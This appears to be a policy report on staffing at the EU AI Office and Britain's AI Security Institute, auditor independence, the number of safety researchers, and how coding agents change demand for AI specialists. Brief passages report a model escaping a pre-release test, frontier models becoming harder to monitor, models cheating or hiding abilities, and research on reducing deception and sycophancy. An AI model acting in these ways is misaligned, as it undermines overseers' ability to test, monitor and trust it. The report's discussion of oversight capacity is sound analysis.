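The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, request access to models, evaluate them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The unit with these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

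Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who wants a much larger office, gives another count, as does Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, describes an official answer to the Parliament that also gives a count.

| Date | All AI Office staff | Staff on the AI Act or AI safety | Source |
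|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | Not given | 36 with the new powers | Stan |

In September 2025 the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. Months after that deadline it had just over 140, so it had either hired fewer than half of the 35 or lost other staff.

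Fortune reported in July 2026 that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would double a unit of 36. But in late September the *New York Times* still put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, so the new staff had either not started or joined other parts of the office. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* puts the number of planned hires at 53, which may include some of the same people.

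Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests models before release. It employed about 250 people in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and now says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its vacancy page listed eight jobs in October 2026, but at least four were only calls for expressions of interest. That is very few openings for an institute of this size, though the number of posts depends on the budget as well as on who applies.

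AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, whereas AISI started with £100 million (about $135 million). In September 2026 the White House asked laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI got its access back after 17 days. Under a rule like that, a shortage of testers at US agencies would also delay British tests.

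### Competing with the laboratories

To test a frontier model properly, people have to get the best performance out of it, build realistic tasks for it and notice when it is cheating. The laboratories want the same people, because the skills that reveal what a model can do also help to improve it. Public employers offer them far less:

| Employer | Pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, posts advertised in 2025 | $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax |
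| AISI, most offers to technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| AISI, director | £100,000 to £162,500 |
| Alan Turing Institute, AI security researcher | £45,505 to £51,465 |
| Leading AI companies, technical staff | Often over $1 million |

The British figures come from job advertisements, including *Director AISI* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and one from The Alan Turing Institute for a post in a government-backed security programme. The figures for the EU and the companies come from Transformer. Public bodies also compete with each other, since a researcher at the Turing Institute could nearly triple their pay at the top of AISI's range.

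The AI Security Institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, but this excludes the allowance that makes up part of its technical pay. Someone with a base of £70,000 and an allowance of £50,000 would get about £20,000 towards a pension, for a total package of about £140,000, or roughly $190,000. An offer of $1 million would still be more than five times as much.

Governments could afford to close the pay gap. Paying 100 technical staff $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, compared with about $20 million at the top of AISI's pay range. The extra $80 million is less than Anthropic spent on compute on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. But a government would have to defend paying a tester several times the prime minister's salary, and the laboratories could raise their offers in response.

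Pay explains only part of the difficulty. AISI has recruited leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind without matching what they could earn there, so some people will evidently accept less money for work they think is important. The AI Office has more trouble hiring than AISI because its process takes months, and some candidates have taken other jobs while waiting. It can employ only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities, while AISI accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, though one of the office's early recruits had come from AISI.

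Britain hires quickly partly by making exceptions to its own recruitment rules. The civil service must normally recruit on merit after an open competition, but its regulator, the Civil Service Commission, allows temporary exceptions in fields such as AI, where the service "simply struggles to recruit" (*Exceptions to recruitment on merit*). AISI used exceptions to fill its posts of Head of Testing and Head of Alignment in April 2025, according to the Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). The approval for the Head of Testing lasts 24 months, so AISI will have to revisit that appointment around April 2027.

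### What has gone undone

The best-documented failure is the EU AI Office's delay in filling two senior posts. More than 100 days into its setup, the office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. Both posts were still empty in September 2025, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The office had no enforcement powers over models at the time, so the effect of the delay is hard to judge.

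The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained those powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A small team can evidently send such requests quickly, but the *New York Times*, in Uuk's summary, found that limited staff and budgets had hampered enforcement, as had fears that strict rules would make Europe less competitive.

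The Hugging Face case raises a legal question that more staff would not have settled. The AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, so it is unclear whether the Act covers an escape from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's 17 days without early access were also a political problem, and more testers would not have helped because nobody would give them the model.

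Checking what companies report about themselves, however, does need skilled people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups say that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results, and urge the Commission to go beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market where necessary. If a laboratory reports that its model failed to produce a working cyberattack, a lawyer can check that the report is complete, but only someone who can rerun the test can tell whether the laboratory tried hard enough.

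How many people this would take is a matter of opinion. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so a unit of 36 has about 1.3 people per company. Eight think tanks want 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That would be about six per company. Most of those who call for more staff also want stricter enforcement. The Czech outlet expects the present team to act mainly on complaints instead of checking every company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI could overstretch its technical staff, but they also credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

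### Who can audit a laboratory?

Governments can also have private firms do some of the checking. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on time will spend the first weeks without those standards.

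Britain appears to have plenty of AI auditors, but few of them could judge whether a frontier model is hiding an ability. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that a British industry with 12,500 jobs in checking and testing AI has grown up around AISI and the 2023 summit on AI safety. The figure comes from a government report of November 2024, only a year after AISI opened, so most of those jobs must have other origins. The report counted 524 firms, only 84 of them specialists in AI assurance, and their work includes checking that hiring software treats applicants fairly.

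The organisations that can test AI models, such as Apollo Research in London and METR in California, are small. They depend on the laboratories for access to unreleased models, and a tester who writes a harsh report may worry about losing access to the next model. METR takes no payment from laboratories for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. This arrangement protects its independence better than a fee would, but METR needs other funding to pay its staff.

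With so few customers, even a firm with good intentions would find it hard to be independent. Under the international ethics code for accountants, an auditor needs extra safeguards if one large public client provides more than 15% of its fees for two years running. Suppose a specialist firm audits all six companies, charges them equally and has no other clients. Each of them then provides

$$\frac{1}{6} \approx 16.7\%$$

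of its income, which is already over the limit. A large accounting firm would stay well below it, because it has thousands of other clients, but it would have to hire frontier specialists from the same small pool. An auditor may also want to work for a client one day, as accountants sometimes do.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation body certify firms that meet them. Certification would make it harder for firms without the relevant skills to sell audits. It could also limit the supply of audits at first, because people who understand the tests would have to assess the applicants. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, may help more in the short run. Several national institutes and independent testers already use it, so a person who learns it at one can start work sooner at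 another.

### How many safety researchers are there?

Regulators, auditors and laboratories all recruit from the people who do technical research on AI safety, and there are not many of them. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, added up the staff of organisations in the field and arrived at about 600 full-time technical researchers. In 2022, McAleese had estimated about 300. Doubling in three years means growth of 26% a year, and at that rate there would be about 800 by the end of 2026:

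$$600 \times 1.26^{1.25} \approx 800$$

The true number depends on who counts as part of the field, which might include a university researcher who spends half the week making models more reliable, or a security engineer at a laboratory. Events in 2026 may also have sped up recruitment. But even if the estimate is too low by half, the 160 enforcement staff that the think tanks want would equal a tenth of the field. Not all of them would have to be technical researchers, since enforcement also needs lawyers and investigators.

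Many newcomers start in fellowships, which pair each fellow with an experienced researcher for a few months. One of the largest, MATS in Berkeley, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It rejects the great majority of applicants. MATS reports that about 80% of its earlier fellows now work in AI safety, but as with Singapore's AI apprenticeship, nobody has compared them with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

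The laboratories also run fellowships. Anthropic said in 2025 that more than 40% of the first group in its programme had joined the company full-time. Hiring these fellows adds to the number of safety researchers, but it helps public institutes only if some of them later leave the company.

### Newcomers or supervisors

If MATS took 120 fellows twice a year and 80% of them stayed in the field, it would supply about 190 researchers annually. A field of 800 that grows by 26% a year needs about 210 new researchers. Some fellows already worked on safety before they joined, so it is hard to tell how many of the 190 would be new to the field. Still, the figures suggest that one fellowship could supply nearly all the newcomers the field needs to keep growing at its recent rate.

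Experienced people seem to be scarcer. MATS needs almost one mentor per fellow (100 for 120 fellows), although mentors do this alongside their own jobs. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), based on MATS staff's interviews with 31 people in the field, found that organisations with 10 to 30 employees most needed people who could manage and support other researchers. AISI's vacancies in October 2026 also tended to be senior. They included an engineering lead, a senior software engineer and a workstream lead, and AISI invited interest from possible research directors. The posts that the AI Office could not fill were for leaders.

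This evidence is thin and may exaggerate the pattern, because an institute can fill junior posts through fellowships without advertising them, and every growing organisation wants more managers. But the pattern matches what British employers said about AI specialists in general, and it explains how a field can turn away most applicants while its employers complain that they cannot find anyone. Expanding the fellowships would require more supervisors, as expanding Singapore's apprenticeship would, and today's fellows will take several years to become supervisors themselves.

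### Can AI do the research?

AI can already do some of the work that fellows do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

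The agents had a great advantage because somebody had already defined each failure and found a way to measure it. An agent could try a method, look at the score and try again hundreds of times. Much of the difficulty in safety research is finding a failure that nobody has described, or telling whether a better score means a safer model. Results from small models also may not carry over to frontier models.

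Judging which research is worth doing has proved harder for AI. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it. So there is no sign yet that this ability improves along with models' skill in mathematics or programming.

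People match the experts' choice only 77% of the time, so the better proposal is often unclear, and a model could lose points for a reasonable disagreement. Carrying out both proposals in each pair would be a fairer test, though far more expensive.

The two studies suggest that AI will relieve the shortage of people who run experiments sooner than the shortage of people who decide which experiments to run. Suppose a team has three senior researchers who can each assess five proposals a week. If AI agents raise the number of proposals from 15 to 150 a week, the researchers can assess only a tenth of them. They could let a model make the first selection, but if it picked the better of two proposals 60% of the time, it would be less accurate than a person, at 77%, and only 10 percentage points better than a coin toss.

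The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk, which gives regulators another reason for caution. An AI tester can run thousands of checks overnight, which would greatly help a unit of 36. But if the tester comes from the company under investigation, or shares a weakness with the model it tests, someone independent still has to check a sample of its work.

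## Will AI itself remove the shortage?

AI agents now write much of the software that AI specialists used to write by hand, and at the leading laboratories they also do part of the research. If one engineer using agents could do the work of several, the shortage of engineers might end without any training programme. Whether it does depends on how much of a specialist's job agents can take over, and on how many more projects firms start once each one needs less work.

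### What agents do and what they leave

Companies mostly give agents small jobs whose results somebody can check. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Seven of the companies used AI mainly to assist individual programmers. Four gave agents fixed tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing error logs, and one had several agents divide work among themselves. One company cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours. But all five companies that gave agents tasks of their own had people check the results, and one required two reviewers.

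The agents lacked information that was scattered across the company or too confidential to send to an outside model. Their work was also hard to judge automatically, because a test can show that a program runs but not that it does what the customer wanted. Two practitioners said that for some difficult tasks, writing the code themselves was faster than checking the AI's. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts who tended to know AI well, so other companies probably rely on agents less.

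In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on software that customers depend on usually gave agents tasks of about a minute or less, though some let agents run for 20 minutes or more on prototypes. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a single developer who delegated much more. Four agents drew up the requirements for a system that had to connect to an outside provider of digital signatures, wrote the code and tested it. A person still checked the finished software and approved its release.

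The remaining work involves people more than code. In an example from *FDE-Gym* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, a vice president at a drilling company wants an AI success story for the November board meeting, but the real bottleneck is the company's monthly claims for downtime credits. An engineer has to discover that, find the contract rule that applies, confirm it with a colleague and get approval from someone who is away that week.

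Companies that have made AI work describe similar difficulties. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) studied 51 successful projects and asked what had been hardest to fix. In 77% of cases the answer was persuading people to change, poor data or redesigning how the work was done. One logistics company wanted AI to read its 100,000 invoices a year, but first had to clear out hundreds of redundant templates. Its staff then checked thousands of the AI's outputs on top of their normal work. However, the hardest part of a project doesn't necessarily take the most hours. The study also left out failed projects, some of which may have had technical problems.

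### If coding takes 90% less time

Suppose a firm needs 100 hours of expert work to put an AI system into use, and 60 of those hours go on coding, including tests and links to other software. If agents cut the coding time by 90%, it falls to 6 hours. The other 40 hours remain, so the same staff can complete

$$\frac{100}{40 + 6} \approx 2.2$$

times as many projects. The result depends on what else changes:

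| Change | Hours per project | Projects the same staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 21% less coding time | 87 | 1.1 times as many |
| 90% less coding time | 46 | 2.2 times as many |
| 90% less coding time, 10 extra hours of checking | 56 | 1.8 times as many |
| No coding time at all | 40 | 2.5 times as many |
| 90% less coding time, other work halved | 26 | 3.8 times as many |

The 21% comes from a randomized trial, cited in *Agentic Agile-V* (2026), that measured how much AI shortened a complex programming task for 96 Google engineers. The trial used older tools than today's agents. The same paper cites a 2026 review of many studies, which found moderate gains overall and smaller ones in large companies. A 90% cut may be realistic for a small new program, but it is optimistic for changes to a bank's 20-year-old software.

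Once coding time has fallen by 90%, even a perfect coding agent could save only another 6 hours, while halving the rest of the work would save 20. Coding would take up 13% of the specialist's time, down from 60%, so a training course that is mostly programming would prepare people for a small part of the job.

### Cheaper projects and the demand for engineers

If firms want no more projects than before, they need fewer than half as many specialist hours, and the shortage probably becomes a surplus. But they need more specialists than they did without agents if they want more than 2.2 times as many projects.

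A lower price alone is unlikely to raise demand that much. Say a project costs $50,000, of which $20,000 pays for experts at $200 an hour and the rest for software, data work and staff time. Agents cut the total to $39,200, or by 22%, and few products more than double their sales after a 22% discount. But demand also grows because better models can do things that were impossible a year earlier. If this raises the number of projects firms want by 30% a year, demand will use up the whole 2.2-fold gain in three years.

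Hiring in 2026 suggests that demand is growing fast for at least one kind of specialist, the forward-deployed engineer, who works inside a customer's organisation, finds out what it needs and builds it. The software company Palantir pioneered the role. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports that American postings for these engineers rose by more than 1,000% in the first eight months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while technology postings as a whole rose by 13%. Median advertised pay was over $188,000, compared with about $145,000 for ordinary software engineers. In India, postings for the role grew nearly 19-fold in the year to June, according to *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (IANS, 2026).

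These percentages start from a low base, and some of the posts are probably older consulting jobs with a fashionable title. The sums companies are investing are stronger evidence of demand. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) reports that OpenAI set up a Deployment Company in May 2026 with more than $4 billion. AWS has announced a $1 billion organisation to place thousands of engineers with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*. At $188,000 each, $1 billion would pay about 5,300 engineers for a year.

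AI companies are therefore hiring people largely for the 40 hours of work that coding agents leave. Agents may eventually do that work too, but they are not yet reliable at it. On *FDE-Gym*, choosing the best AI set-up for each task gives a score of only 0.70. A customer couldn't know in advance which set-up to choose for each task, and using any single one throughout would score lower. Weak models sometimes made changes that left the customer worse off.

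### Can AI make up for a lack of education?

AI could also ease a shortage by letting less educated people do work that used to need a graduate. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any later degree. Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria, and had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI.

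| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Later score without AI, for those who had not used it | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later score without AI, for those who had been given it | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Scores are in standard deviations above the average for less educated people without AI. With AI, the less educated group did much better than graduates and near-graduates without it, and the gap between the groups shrank by 75%. Most of that gain disappeared when people no longer had the assistant. Less educated people who had been given AI kept a small advantage on the later questions, while the more educated group's gain was too small to be statistically significant.

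Among people who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent longer than average on the task did no better on it than those who worked faster, but they scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher on the questions afterwards. Nobody assigned people to work slowly, so the slower ones may have been more careful to begin with. People who spent a long time on the task and asked for little help also did well afterwards, which suggests that effort mattered more than the assistant.

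The later questions followed immediately and concerned the same problem, so they tested understanding and memory more than lasting skill. The experiment is good evidence that AI can replace some education in ordinary office work, as long as people still have access to AI. Nobody in the experiment built an AI system, so it is weak evidence about AI specialists. Studies of programmers have produced mixed results on who benefits. Cruces and colleagues cite three experiments with 4,867 developers in which the less experienced gained more from an AI assistant, and a study of over 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

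### Fewer beginners now, fewer experts later

AI might relieve the shortage of specialists for a few years and then make it worse, if firms use agents instead of hiring beginners. The best-known evidence is from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who analyse payroll records of millions of American workers from the company ADP. Their August 2026 revision finds no sign of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in less exposed occupations it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore about

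$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

lower than if it had kept pace. By the same measure the gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap, and most of the difference comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that AI may not be the cause of worsening prospects in the jobs exposed to it. Using American unemployment claims, they find that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its launch. The rise closely followed interest rates, and once they allow for those, exposure to AI explains almost nothing more. They also find, from LinkedIn profiles, that people who graduated from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs, and that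 this gap also opened before ChatGPT.

However, unemployment claims are a poor guide to graduates who have never had a job, and the data on graduates' jobs end in 2024, so they miss the gap's recent widening. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the revised payroll study, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap kept growing well after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. But they concede that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. AI may well explain part of the gap, but it is unclear how much.

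Hiring fewer beginners reduces the future supply of experts, whatever the cause. Suppose an occupation has 10,000 experienced people, of whom 500 leave each year. Firms hire 1,000 beginners a year, and half of them become experienced after five years, which keeps the total steady. If firms start to hire only 800 beginners a year, the number of experienced people stays the same for five years, then falls by 100 a year. After ten years of decline, it is 10% lower. Firms that respond to the decline by hiring more beginners will wait five years for the first of them to become experienced.

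Agents also make it harder for a firm to justify training a beginner. Suppose a beginner costs $80,000 a year and writes simple code that would otherwise cost $65,000, so the training costs the firm $15,000. If an agent can write the same code for $5,000, the training costs $75,000, unless the firm finds the beginner something more useful to do. Rivals can still poach the beginner once trained. Unlike high interest rates, which are temporary, this cost would remain for as long as agents are cheaper at the simple work.

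Some firms do find useful work for beginners. The logistics company in Pereira and colleagues' study put two junior IT staff on its invoice project from the first day so that it could run the system without outside help. Graduates with relevant knowledge also seem to have an advantage. Frank and colleagues found that those whose university courses covered more of the tasks AI can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT appeared. They also earned more in their first job if the occupation was highly exposed to AI. The course records end in 2017, so the advantage came from subjects like computing in general, not from learning to use chatbots.

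### Planning a three-year programme

A three-year training programme that starts in January 2027 will produce its first graduates at the end of 2029. Frank and colleagues cite research on the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Over the whole period from 2019, that length took roughly seven months to double, but from 2024 onwards it took only about three. Over three years, the slower rate would increase that length from one day to about seven working weeks, and the faster rate would multiply it by more than 4,000. Neither trend has to continue, and a 50% success rate is too low for many uses, but a syllabus written in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2029.

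Experience may keep its value longer than textbook knowledge. In the payroll study, employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on written, standardised knowledge, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Courses that teach the interface of a current chatbot will probably go out of date fastest.

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will be able to do specialists' work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, the programme's graduates will enter the market just as AI becomes able to do nearly all their technical work. That would end the shortage of specialists and remove most of the reason to train them.

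Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. On this view, firms will still be reorganising around AI in 2030 and will need people who can help. A three-year programme then makes sense if it teaches how a business works as well as how to build AI.

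Both forecasts could be right, because AI might match the best experts by 2030 while hospitals and insurers need another ten years to change how they work. In that case the programme's graduates would still have jobs, but mostly choosing problems, getting access to data and persuading colleagues, not programming.

A student doesn't need to know which forecast is right to decide whether to enrol. Say the three years cost $60,000 in fees and lost earnings, and then raise pay by $15,000 a year. If the advantage lasts ten years, the student gains $90,000 overall, and if it lasts only one, the student loses $45,000. With a probability $p$ of the short-lived advantage, the expected gain in dollars is

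$$90{,}000(1-p) - 45{,}000p$$

which is positive as long as $p$ is below two-thirds. Patel's forecast, taken as certain, rules the programme out. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that Patel published in November 2026, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. A student who agreed, and who treated that as the only risk, should enrol.

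The programme could reduce the risk by awarding a useful qualification after each year. A student who sees in 2028 that agents have taken over the work could then stop after spending $20,000 instead of $60,000. Placing students with firms from the start would also help, because the students would gain experience while it is still scarce and the firms could tell the college what to stop teaching.
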